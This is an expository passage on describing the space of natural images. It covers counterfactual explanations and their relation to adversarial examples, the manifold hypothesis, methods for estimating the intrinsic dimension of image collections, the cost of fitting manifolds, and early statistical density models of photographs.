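# Modelling the space of natural images and measuring how far an image lies from it

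## Why explaining image classifiers needs a description of real images

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has three numbers for each pixel (one each for red, green and blue), or 3,072 in all. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of this size that machine-learning researchers use for tests, stores each photograph as such a list, with 1,024 bytes of red, then 1,024 of green, then 1,024 of blue (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). If each number gets its own axis, the photograph becomes a single point in a space with 3,072 axes, called pixel space. The number of axes, D, grows quickly with the size of the image; a photograph from a 12-megapixel phone camera is a point in a space with D = 36 million. Two images are close together in pixel space when their pixel values differ little.

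An image of the CIFAR-10 size has 3,072 bytes, each of which can take 256 values, so there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Almost all of them look like television static. Natural images, the kind a camera records of the world, fill a tiny part of pixel space, and researchers in vision science, statistics and machine learning have put much work into describing that part. One reason to describe it is to help explain what image classifiers do.

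A classifier is a function that takes a point in pixel space and returns a label, usually by assigning a probability to each label on a fixed list. The CIFAR-10 list has ten labels, including airplane, cat and truck. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies a neural network that labels 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. A generative model instead produces images that resemble those in its training set. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses the generative model BigGAN to make test pictures. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a colour image 128 pixels square.

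A density gives the probability per unit of volume at each point of pixel space. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) fitted one to photographs 64 pixels square and found that densely textured images had low density and sparse ones had high density. A denoiser takes a noisy image and returns the average of the clean images that could have produced it. Given a face under heavy noise, an ideal denoiser returns a blurred face, because many sharp faces fit the noisy one and averaging them smooths out their differences. Diffusion models, which are used for much current image synthesis, start from pure noise and apply a denoiser in many small steps.

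### The search for a counterfactual

A modern classifier computes its answer with millions of parameters, and a list of them would explain nothing to a person whom the answer affects. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations instead, with the European Union's data protection law in mind. A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have to differ for a model to give another output. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. This doesn't tell the applicant how the model works, but the applicant can check the income figure, contest its use, or know what to aim for next time. Many such statements are true of any one decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell consider the best one to be the one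 that changes as little as possible, and so describes what they call, using a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals, the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently.

To find that world they set up a minimisation. In slightly simplified notation, the search looks for the input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the model with its weights held fixed, and y′ is the wanted output. The first term is the classifier error, the squared gap between the output for x′ and y′. The second is the distance between x′ and x. The number λ sets how much the error counts relative to the distance. When λ is small, the solution stays close to x and misses the target, so Wachter and colleagues solve the problem, raise λ, and solve it again until the output is close enough to y′. The distance term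 then determines which of the many inputs with the wanted output the search settles on. Any optimiser that can train a network can also search for a counterfactual, because the search adjusts the input in the same way that training adjusts the weights. Because the search can get stuck in local minima, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result; the others can serve as alternative explanations.

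As a first choice for d, they suggested adding up the absolute changes in all the variables, after dividing each change by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread in the data. A change of ten points then counts for less in a variable that ranges widely than in one that hardly varies. Using a sum of absolute values also tends to leave most variables unchanged, which makes the explanations short.

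Wachter and colleagues first tested their method on a network that predicts the grades of law students from three variables: earlier grade average, score on the LSAT entrance examination, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They searched for the changes that would give a student an average predicted score. The optimiser treated each variable as a number that could take any value, and it returned solutions in which a student's race was −0.65 or −0.4. Such solutions have a low value of the objective but don't describe a possible student. Wachter and colleagues therefore fixed race at 0 or 1 and let the search adjust only the other variables. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, the unconstrained search had returned a race of 0.1 and an LSAT score of 34.4. The constrained search left the grade average unchanged and returned a race of 0 and an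 LSAT score of 33.5. This result is intelligible, and it is useful to the student because it reveals that the prediction depended on race. In a second test, on the risk of diabetes, they kept every variable within the range seen in the training data.

Both repairs require somebody who knows what each variable means to write down the values it can have, one variable at a time.

### The same search on a photograph

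Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had run nearly the same search on images, though not to produce explanations. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes the classifier assign x + r to a chosen wrong class. In practice they minimised c·|r| plus the classifier's loss for that class. Dividing by c gives the objective above with λ = 1/c, apart from the measures of error and distance.

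For every network and image they tried, the search succeeded with a change that people could hardly see. AlexNet, then a leading network, classified a series of altered photographs as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Szegedy and colleagues named such images adversarial examples, meaning inputs changed so slightly that people see no difference in content, yet a classifier gives a wrong answer. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas changes found by the search, roughly a sixteenth as large, left none. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of another network,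 GoogLeNet, by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file.

This weakness persists after more than a decade of work on it. The network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 scores 0% when an adversary can shift each pixel value by up to 8/255. Robust classifiers, which are trained to keep their answer under small worst-case changes, do better but still lose a good deal of accuracy. The most accurate of the four that Reznik and colleagues tested classifies 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 62.3% when an adversary can shift each pixel value by up to 4/255.

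Wachter and colleagues knew of the connection and described the adversarial search as a counterfactual "by a different name". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, wrote both as the same optimisation problem and distinguished them in two other ways. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, judged against the true label, while a counterfactual explanation need not be. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close. He illustrates the first difference with handwritten digits. If a search turns a 6 into a 5 by altering the stroke at the lower left, a human reader would also call the result a 5, and learns which stroke the classifier relies on. If the search instead adds stray dots around a 0 and the classifier answers 5, the reader still sees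 a 0. The objective contains no term for the true label, so it cannot favour the first kind of result over the second. The search favours whichever needs the smaller change, which on photographs, with an ordinary classifier and an ordinary distance, is the adversarial one.

### Why pixels have no list of allowed values

A repair like the one for race, restricting each pixel to values it can have, does not rule out adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues already required every pixel value of x + r to stay between 0 and 1, the full range for a pixel, and every adversarial example they found satisfies this requirement.

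Salvatore and colleagues show that the requirement excludes little. They start from static, with each of the 3,072 values drawn at random between 0 and 1, and repeatedly adjust the values to raise the probability that the network assigns to the class "cat". After each adjustment they move any value outside the allowed range back into it, and they stop when the probability passes 90%. The resulting images still look like static to a person, but the network classifies them as cats, and every value is within the allowed range.

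An array of numbers is a photograph because of the relations among the numbers. Shuffling a photograph's pixels keeps every pixel but destroys the picture. A race of −0.65 is impossible whatever the student's LSAT score, but a single pixel can have any brightness, and whether that brightness fits depends on thousands of other pixels. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats variables as if they were independent. They defended this for tables of personal data, partly because a person checking a record for errors can reasonably treat the errors as independent. With three variables, or eight, a reader can also notice an odd combination without help. In an image, nearly all the structure is in how the pixels depend on one another. Simple rules about this dependence, such as that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, exclude static but are of little use for detecting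 a change fainter than the grain of an ordinary photograph.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, give another reason to treat photographs differently from tables. People understand what income and examination scores mean, but explaining why a picture counts as a building by the redness of one pixel would help nobody. This is also a reason not to carry over the preference for few changes from tables to images. Browne and Swift cite experiments in which altering a single pixel was enough, in most cases, to make a network misclassify an image. Such a counterfactual is about as sparse as possible, and the change is visible, but it explains no more than a faint change does.

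### Close, and also possible

Wachter and colleagues suggested two reasons why the search goes wrong for images. They wrote that the standard work on adversarial examples had not used appropriate distance functions, and tended to favour small changes to many variables over larger changes to a few. They also wrote that the altered images fall slightly outside the "space of real-images". In later terminology, these images are off-manifold, where the data manifold is a smooth surface of fewer than D dimensions on or near which the images of interest are thought to lie. Wachter and colleagues introduced this second explanation with the word "informally". They did not define the space or measure how far any image lies from it, and they cited only one preliminary investigation in support.

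The paper concludes that when one computes a counterfactual by looking for a close possible world, it is at least as important that the solution is a possible world as that it is close to the starting point. Before counterfactuals can reliably explain data such as natural images, further research has to find out how to characterise such high-dimensional and highly structured spaces. Closeness remains part of the objective, and counterfactual images remain a reasonable aim, but they depend on a description of real images that the paper does not supply.

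The demand has since become routine. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, start from essentially the same objective and warn that on images it can become an adversarial attack. They ask that a counterfactual image have validity (the prediction changes to the target), proximity (the change is small) and plausibility, which they interpret technically as lying within the data manifold. *LeapFactual* (2025) also warns that too much weight on similarity can yield adversarial examples, and describes generative models as the standard way to keep counterfactuals within the distribution of real data. Browne and Swift doubt that being off the manifold is what distinguishes an adversarial example. So do Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, who instead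 seek a better measure of distance between images.

This leaves three questions open. The first is whether the set of real images is a thin surface in pixel space, a cloud that is dense in some places and sparse in others, or something else. The second is how to measure an image's distance from that set using only a finite collection of photographs. The third is whether that distance, if it can be measured, is small for images that explain a classifier's answer and large for images that merely fool it.

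## The manifold hypothesis and the dimension of sets of images

Researchers usually assume that real images form a thin, smooth surface in pixel space, called the data manifold. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption the manifold hypothesis. Here, a "surface" can have a dimension d of 4 or 40 as well as 2.

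In dSprites, a collection of very simple pictures, every image is 64 pixels square and shows one shape in shades of grey (a square, an ellipse or a heart), so each image is a point in a pixel space with D = 4,096. A program can draw any of the hearts from four numbers: its size, its angle, and its horizontal and vertical position. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) treats the hearts as a manifold of dimension 4, in which the size and the two positions each vary between two limits and the angle runs round a circle. The squares and the ellipses form separate manifolds, because shifting, turning or scaling a heart cannot make it a square.

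A set is a manifold of dimension d if, around each of its points, one can smoothly label the nearby points with d numbers so that no two points share a label. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which one can move and stay in the set. By definition, it is the same everywhere on the manifold.

One such direction comes from moving the heart slightly to the right and subtracting the old image from the new one. The difference is another array of 4,096 numbers, close to zero nearly everywhere. If the heart is bright on a dark background, the numbers are positive along its right edge and negative along its left. As the distance moved shrinks, the difference divided by that distance approaches a fixed direction in pixel space. Turning the heart, scaling it and moving it vertically give three more directions. These four and all their combinations make up the tangent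 space, a flat four-dimensional space that touches the manifold at this image. The other 4,092 independent directions lead away from the heart images, and adding faint static moves the image almost entirely along them. The manifold itself is curved. The midpoint of the straight line between an image of a heart on the left and one of a heart on the right is a picture of two faint hearts, which can't be produced by any choice of the four numbers.

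Even here, smoothness depends on how the shapes are drawn. If every pixel is either black or white, a very small shift changes nothing, and a slightly larger one abruptly switches a pixel from one colour to the other. Koulakis and Seibold therefore redrew the shapes with softer edges, and they warn that very fine steps at a fixed resolution still produce artefacts. A set of pixel arrays can look like a manifold at one scale and not at another, which matters a good deal for photographs.

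### Two premises and a gap

Nobody can write down the list of numbers that generates all photographs, so the case for the hypothesis has to be indirect. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues start from two familiar properties of photographs, which one can set out as an argument:

1. Anyone who fills an array with random pixel values will, for all practical purposes, never get a natural image.
2. Anyone who has a natural image can deform it slightly and get another natural image.
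3. So natural images lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension than pixel space.

Both premises are very plausible, and recent work on denoisers gives the claim about deformations some direct support. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) examine the Jacobian of a denoiser, the table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. Its leading directions are the changes that the denoiser preserves most, and so the ones most like natural variation. In photographs these are smooth deformations along the contours of the image, the closest equivalent a photograph has to the four tangent directions of the heart. For a test picture of separate short strokes lying along a hidden line, the leading directions join the strokes into a continuous contour.

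However, the conclusion does not follow. In the space of 64-by-64 grey-scale images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the arrays whose pixels all lie within 0.05 of a given photograph form a cube with sides of 0.1. The cube occupies 10⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the space's volume, so random draws will almost certainly never land in it, and one can move a little from any point inside and stay inside. Both premises hold for the cube, yet it extends in all 4,096 directions. The fact that random arrays don't look like photographs is evidence that photographs occupy little volume, but a set can have almost no volume and still have full dimension. Cameras produce sets somewhat like this cube, since two exposures of the same still scene differ slightly in nearly every pixel.

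The premises also do not imply that the dimension is the same around every photograph. A picture of a single balloon against a clear sky may allow few natural deformations, while a picture of gravel may allow a great many. The premises are consistent with this variation, but a single manifold is not, because it has the same dimension everywhere.

Camera noise pushes the literal dimension towards D, but rounding pushes it to 0. An image file stores whole numbers, so the set of all photographs of a given size is finite, and a finite set of points has dimension 0. Any number between 0 and D has to refer to some range of scales.

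Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call exact support on a manifold a choice about how to represent low-dimensional structure. (The support of a distribution is, roughly, the smallest set that holds all its probability.) One can relax this choice by letting the dimension vary, allowing corners and crossings, or requiring only that most of the probability lie near a manifold. They defend the exact version as a useful first step even for people who think it is "slightly off".

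Another argument for the manifold hypothesis comes from learning. The number of examples that a general method needs to estimate a density grows exponentially with D, but if the data lie on or near a manifold, it grows exponentially with d. Generative models do learn from the photographs available, so photographs seem to have structure that makes the task easier. But low dimension is only one kind of helpful structure, and the argument gives no reason to prefer it to others. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends mostly on attempts to measure d.

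### A surface made of tiny patches

One early study, *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images* (Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues, 2007), examined patches of 3 by 3 grey pixels, each of which is a point in a space of only nine dimensions. The patches came from an existing collection of photographs. *From Loops to Klein Bottles* reports that the people who prepared them left out nearly uniform patches, which would otherwise have dominated the data. According to *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches*, Lee, Pedersen and Mumford had already found that most high-contrast patches lie near a circle. Carlsson and colleagues also found a dense two-dimensional surface with the topology of a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no edge and no inside.

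This odd shape comes from the two angles that describe a typical patch in the dense region. The brightness of such a patch changes in one direction only, as it does across an edge or a thin line. It can be written as c·s² + e·s, where s is the position along that direction and c² + e² = 1 fixes the contrast. When c is zero the patch is a ramp from dark to bright, and when e is zero it is a bright or dark line. One angle gives the direction of change, and the other gives the mixture of ramp and line. The pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, but two different pairs describe each patch. This is because turning the direction by 180 degrees replaces s by −s, which reverses the ramp and leaves the line unchanged, just as changing the sign of e does. Gluing together the points of the torus that describe the same patch gives a Klein bottle.

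To test this on data, Carlsson and colleagues used their persistent homology program PLEX, which joins points closer than some threshold, counts the holes in the resulting shape, and records which holes survive as the threshold grows. The pixel grid does not seem to cause the pattern. According to lecture slides from LTCC, a London centre for graduate mathematics courses, when the experiment was repeated with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, true vertical and horizontal were still more common in the patches than the directions of the sensor's rows and columns.

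The Klein bottle is a two-dimensional surface found in patches from real photographs. It describes only the densest part of the high-contrast 3-by-3 patches, and photographs also contain patches from less dense regions. It also doesn't describe how patches fit together in an image. A 64-by-64-pixel image contains 3,844 overlapping patches of this size, and the way they fit together is most of what makes the array of pixels a picture.

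### Counting neighbours

For whole images, researchers have estimated dimension from the distances between neighbours. If points fill a line evenly, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of others within that radius. On a flat sheet, it multiplies the number by 4, and on a manifold of dimension d, by 2 to the power d. One can therefore estimate d from how fast the number of neighbours grows with the radius.

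Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this idea to standard collections of images. Let T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₖ be the distances in pixel space from an image x to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. The estimate of the dimension at x is

d̂(x) = 1 / average of log(Tₖ / Tⱼ), taken over j = 1, …, k − 1

In a space of many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, so the neighbours are all at about the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. The estimate is about 9.5 if a typical neighbour lies at 90% of the distance of the kth, and about 33 if it lies at 97%. To get one number for a whole collection, Pope and colleagues average the reciprocals of the estimates over all images and invert the result. The derivation assumes that the images are independent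 draws from a density that is constant across each neighbourhood, which they say may or may not hold for photographs.

The estimates were very low. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs with 150,528 numbers each, they ranged from 26 to 43, depending on k. Pope and colleagues also tested the method on images whose dimension they could bound. They held all but 32 of BigGAN's 128 inputs at zero, so the pictures it made could not have a dimension above 32. They also added random noise in 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which makes the dimension at least 2,560.

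| Images | Known limit on the dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN dogs, 8 free inputs | at most 8 | 6 to 12 |
| BigGAN dogs, 32 free inputs | at most 32 | 16 to 28 |
| BigGAN dogs, 64 free inputs | at most 64 | 20 to 32 |
| BigGAN dogs, 128 free inputs | at most 128 | 20 to 32 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise in 256 directions | at least 256 | 20 to 28 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise in 2,560 directions | at least 2,560 | 136 to 197 |
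| MNIST (handwritten digits) | none | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | none | 26 to 43 |

The method does well for small dimensions. Above about 30, its estimate hardly changes as inputs are added, at least with the 10,000 pictures in this test, and the noise experiments show that it can be too low by a factor of more than ten. Pope and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of images. The typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks very slowly as a collection grows. Halving it on a manifold of dimension 40 takes 2^40 (about a trillion) times as many images. The neighbours therefore stay far away, which makes the assumption of an even density across the neighbourhood doubtful. An estimate of 43 for ImageNet is in the range where the method saturates, so it is best read as a rough lower bound.

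The dimension of CIFAR-10 remains uncertain because estimates vary widely by method. Pope and colleagues get 21 with k = 5, while three other estimators give 7, 11 and 96. Pope and colleagues set these aside because all three are inaccurate on BigGAN images generated from ten free inputs. That is a fair reason to prefer their own method at dimension 10, but the method that gives 96 did well on high-dimensional cubes, where theirs is weak.

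The ranking of collections is more trustworthy than the dimension estimates themselves. MNIST has a lower estimate than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 a lower one than ImageNet, whatever the value of k. With images of letters in various fonts, each added kind of transformation (scaling, shifting, rotating, shearing) raised the estimate. Whatever the method measures also affects learning. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in BigGAN pictures, and the networks needed more examples when more of BigGAN's inputs were allowed to vary. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, which multiplies D by 256, barely changed the number of examples needed.

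### One surface or several

In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose that images lie on several manifolds that have gaps between them and may differ in dimension. They find a single manifold, which has only one dimension throughout, implausible even for handwritten digits. An 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. One can also imagine changing any 2 gradually into any other 2, but changing a 2 into an 8 produces shapes along the way that are neither.

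Brown and colleagues test for the gaps using a limitation of many generators. Such a generator continuously maps random points in its latent space, the space of codes from which it makes images, to pixel space. They prove that if the codes form one connected region, so does the support of the generated images. A generator of this kind trained on separate groups must therefore put some images in the gaps. So they trained one generator per class, with the same total computation as a single generator for the whole collection, and compared the results by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better).

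With one type of generator, the score improved from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting these collections at random rather than by class made the scores worse, so having more networks does not by itself explain the gain. On a collection of house numbers, the differences were within the noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, the score worsened from 145.0 to 209.9, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class.

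They call disconnected support the simplest explanation of the gains, but two crowded regions joined by a thinly populated bridge would also be easier to learn separately, and a thin bridge is hard to tell from a gap using a score computed on finite samples. Photographs may be connected by such a bridge. In the density that Guth and colleagues fitted, lowering the contrast of a photograph raises its probability, so a path of probable images leads from any photograph to uniform grey and from there to any other photograph.

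The claim about dimension rests on applying the neighbour-counting formula to each class separately. The estimates vary widely between classes in every collection except the house numbers, for every value of k that Brown and colleagues tried. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still treats this as evidence for a union of manifolds, but the formula's bias remains. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with a BigGAN that takes 120 inputs, and estimated their dimension at 22. When they mixed these with an equal number of pictures whose estimated dimension was 3, the estimate for the mixture was 5. An average of reciprocals gives much more weight to low values, so a collection can have a low estimate even when some of its members have a much higher dimension.

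Brown and colleagues leave open the possibility that the dimension varies within a connected piece. Examining this requires an estimate of the dimension at each image that does not depend on the image having close neighbours in the collection.

### Reading the dimension from added noise

Diffusion models can estimate an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is the dimension of the manifold the image lies on. They do this by measuring how the density at that image falls as added noise spreads the probability out.

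Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose all the probability sits at one point of a plane, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The probability spreads over a blob with an area proportional to σ², so doubling σ divides the density at the centre by 4. If the probability lies evenly along a line instead, noise along the line changes nothing, because as much arrives from the neighbours as leaves for them. Only the noise across the line thins the density, and doubling σ divides it by 2. If the probability covers the plane evenly, the density stays the same. In general the noise dilutes the density only in the D − d directions perpendicular to the manifold, so for small σ the density at x is proportional to σ to the power −(D − d). Taking logarithms gives

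d(x) = D + the slope of log p(x, σ) against log σ, as σ approaches zero

where p(x, σ) is the density at x after adding the noise. For a heart in dSprites the slope is −4,092, and adding 4,096 gives 4.

An earlier method trained a separate model at each of several noise levels and fitted a straight line through the results. FLIPD, an estimator by Kamkari and colleagues, gets the slope from a single diffusion model, which supplies the score s, the gradient of the log-probability, at every noise level. In the simplest case, where noise is added without rescaling the image, the slope equals σ² times the sum of the squared length of s and the trace of its Jacobian (the sum of the rates at which each component of s changes along its own axis). If the manifold is flat, the score is zero on it, and elsewhere points straight back towards it with length equal to the distance divided by σ². At a point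 on the manifold, the trace is therefore −(D − d)/σ², which gives the expected slope of −(D − d). The method needs no comparison between images and works even with large models such as Stable Diffusion.

Kamkari and colleagues had proved the formula only for flat manifolds, which photographs don't form. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, extended the proof to smooth curved manifolds and to unions of manifolds of different dimensions, provided that a minimum distance separates the manifolds in the union. Their proof also requires the density on the manifold to be continuous and positive at x, and the average squared distance from x, measured along x's own manifold, to be finite. The log-density was already known to follow a straight line in log σ up to a bounded remainder, but a bounded remainder can still oscillate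 and change the slope. The new proof shows that the slope of the remainder goes to zero.

They prove a companion result for noise spread evenly over a small ball. In this case, d is the rate at which the logarithm of the probability inside the ball grows with the logarithm of its radius. Counting neighbours relies on the same principle, but uses a count instead of a probability. A diffusion model can estimate that probability at radii where a collection of photographs has no neighbours to count.

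The theorem assumes that the data lie on manifolds, so it cannot be used to test whether they do. It also describes the limit as σ goes to zero with the exact score, whereas in practice one has a trained network and must stop at some small positive σ. If photographs carry camera noise in every direction, the limit is D, and the interesting information is in the estimates at nonzero σ.

### A different dimension for each photograph

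Guth and colleagues keep the noise level in the definition instead of sending it to zero. Let t be the variance of the noise. Their effective dimension of an image x at scale t is the mean squared error of the ideal denoiser, summed over all pixels, divided by t:

d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) · E‖x − x̂(y)‖²

Here y is x plus noise, x̂(y) is the denoiser's output, and E is the average over the noise. For the heart, the added noise has a total squared size of about 4,096·t. An ideal denoiser for dSprites can remove nearly all of it, because no heart looks like static. It cannot remove the small part of the noise along the four tangent directions, because a heart with that noise looks exactly like a heart in a slightly different position. The remaining error is 4·t, so the effective dimension is 4. In a photograph of gravel, even an ideal denoiser often cannot distinguish the noise from the gravel's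 texture.

Guth and colleagues prove that the slope of the log-probability, as in FLIPD, gives the same number if it is averaged over the noisy images around x and σ is kept finite. The dimension can then fall or rise as the scale grows. A short, narrow ribbon has dimension 2 from very close up, 1 from further off and 0 from far away. A long thread wound tightly over a sheet has dimension 1 close up and 2 from a distance.

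They measured this with their density model of 64 × 64 grey-scale ImageNet photographs, for which D = 4,096, the same as for dSprites. At noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², with pixel values between 0 and 1, the images' dimensions span almost the whole range up to 4,096. Sparse images, such as a small object on a blank background, have low dimensions even when the noise is very faint, while densely textured images have nearly full dimension even when the noise is fairly strong.

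The low end of this range is less secure. Pixel values come in steps of 1/256, so variances below about 10⁻⁵ correspond to noise finer than the data can record, and the model was not trained on variances below 10⁻⁹. Neither problem affects variances from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², which correspond to noise with a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 25 grey levels out of 255. These include the levels that matter for changes people can barely see.

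If this is right, no single low-dimensional manifold contains all photographs, and dividing them by class does not help much, since a class like "dog" includes dogs on snow and dogs in long grass. The term "off-manifold" also becomes less useful, because around a heavily textured photograph there may be almost no direction in which a faint change would leave the local spread of plausible images.

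Defenders of the hypothesis have several replies. One is that the definition refers to an ideal denoiser, while the numbers come from a trained network. Errors that a better network would avoid can show up as extra dimensions, and we would expect a network to make such errors on textures. Correcting for this may lower some of the figures, but the correction would have to be enormous to bring gravel down to 40.

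Another reply is that the low and high estimates describe different scales. The nearest neighbour of a photograph in a collection usually shows a different scene, so counting neighbours measures differences between scenes, which are much coarser than grain. Guth and colleagues also find that the effective dimension falls towards zero when the noise is very strong. The estimates of 26 to 43 for ImageNet and of several thousand for some of its images can then both be roughly true. This seems to be the best defence, though it gives up the idea that the set of photographs has a dimension independent of scale.

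Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, define the intrinsic dimension at scale r as 1 plus the logarithm of the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the support. For a flat piece of dimension m and width R, this is about m·log(R/r). A set that fills all of pixel space but is very thin in most directions can still have a low dimension in this sense, as long as r is larger than its thickness. Two of the paper's authors, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, also took part in the measurements on ImageNet. The paper assumes low dimension to prove that diffusion models can work without being given the noise level, and it calls this assumption mild, citing Pope and colleagues and Brown and colleagues among others. But the proof needs a radius far smaller than the faintest noise in the process. At such a radius textured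 photographs appear to have nearly full dimension, and the cited estimates come from much coarser scales. The definition is sound, but it is doubtful that photographs satisfy the assumption at the scale where the proof uses it.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues would probably defend the assumption of an exact manifold as useful. It has explained, for instance, why models that can represent thin sets, such as diffusion models, tend to make better images than models that spread probability through all of pixel space. Such usefulness can justify an idealisation, but for measuring how far an image is from the real ones, it also matters whether the idealisation is accurate at the distances being measured.

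### The price of fitting a surface

Suppose that photographs did lie on a smooth manifold of known dimension. One would still have to find it from examples, and statisticians have worked out what this costs in the worst case. Genovese and colleagues (2012), whose theorem Koulakis and Seibold restate, consider all smooth, closed manifolds of dimension d that do not bend too sharply or come too close to themselves. The examples are n points spread evenly over the manifold and displaced slightly at right angles to it. The error is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either surface, the true one or the fitted one, to the other surface. Even for the best possible method, the expected error on the hardest manifold shrinks no faster than

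n^(−2/(2+d))

and some method comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate. D does not appear in the exponent. This is the good news for anyone working with large images, but the exponent gets small quickly as d grows. To halve the error one must multiply n by 2 to the power (2+d)/2. At d = 4 that means 8 times the data, at d = 20 about 2,000 times, and at d = 40 about 2 million times. At d = 1,000, a modest figure by the measurements of Guth and colleagues, the factor has 151 digits. Nor is the method that nearly attains the rate one that anybody could run, since the computation is infeasible.

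A worst-case rate can be far too pessimistic for the manifolds that occur in practice. Checking this requires images whose true manifold is known, so Koulakis and Seibold built their benchmark. They drew the dSprites shapes at closely spaced values of all four parameters, and did the same for photographs of 20 objects from the COIL-20 collection, varying the angle of view, the scale and the rotation of the image. On such a grid, differences between neighbouring images give the tangent directions, the curvature and the volume almost exactly.

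They then fitted manifolds to between 1% and 100% of the available images, and measured the largest distance from any of 500 evenly spread test images to the fitted manifold. One method fits a flat piece to the neighbourhood of each point. The other is a β-VAE, a neural network that compresses each image into a small latent space and reconstructs it. With both methods, the error fell more slowly than Genovese and colleagues' rate for d = 4. The decline was closer to n^(−1/d), which Fefferman and colleagues had derived as an upper bound for a different method, and for the β-VAE it was sometimes even slower. At a rate of n^(−1/d), halving the error takes 16 times as much data if d = 4 and about a trillion times as much if d = 40.

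Theory predicts roughly this rate for the flat pieces, as it does for any method that ignores curvature. The β-VAE could in principle follow the curvature but seems not to have done so here, though Koulakis and Seibold tried only one standard configuration. They also chose the constants in all the bounds to fit the observed curves, so the comparison covers only how fast the error falls, not how large it is. The benchmark stops at four or five dimensions because a dense grid in more would be too large to draw.

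The results contain no evidence that simple images are much easier to fit than the worst case. Yet networks learn to denoise photographs well from about 100,000 examples, which is far too few to fit an arbitrary surface of dimension 1,000, or even 40, to high accuracy. Guth and colleagues conclude that the dimensions they measured are too high to explain why learning succeeds, and that the probability of natural images must have some further regularity that nobody has yet described.

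## Models that assign a probability to every image

A probability density p(x) can describe photographs without fixing their dimension in advance, because it represents thin regions, thick regions and the sparsely populated bridges between them in the same way, by its value at each point. These values must be zero or more and must integrate to 1 over pixel space. The second condition causes most of the difficulty. There are about 10^9,860 possible grey-scale images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels, too many for any computer to sum over. The main families of density model differ in how they avoid computing this sum.

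### Spectra, wavelets and textures

Before researchers could train large networks on photographs, they described photographs with simple statistics. Any image is a sum of gratings, striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls as a wave, and one such statistic, the power spectrum, gives the power, or squared strength, of these gratings at each spatial frequency (the number of waves that fit across the image). In photographs, power falls roughly as one over the frequency squared, while in static it is the same at every frequency. Another statistic is the distribution of wavelet coefficients, the responses of small filters that each pick out brightness changes of one size and direction at one place. In photographs, most coefficients are close to zero and a few are very large, because much of a typical scene is smooth and edges are rare. Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping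 Useful Noise*, count both among the classical results that set photographs apart from static.

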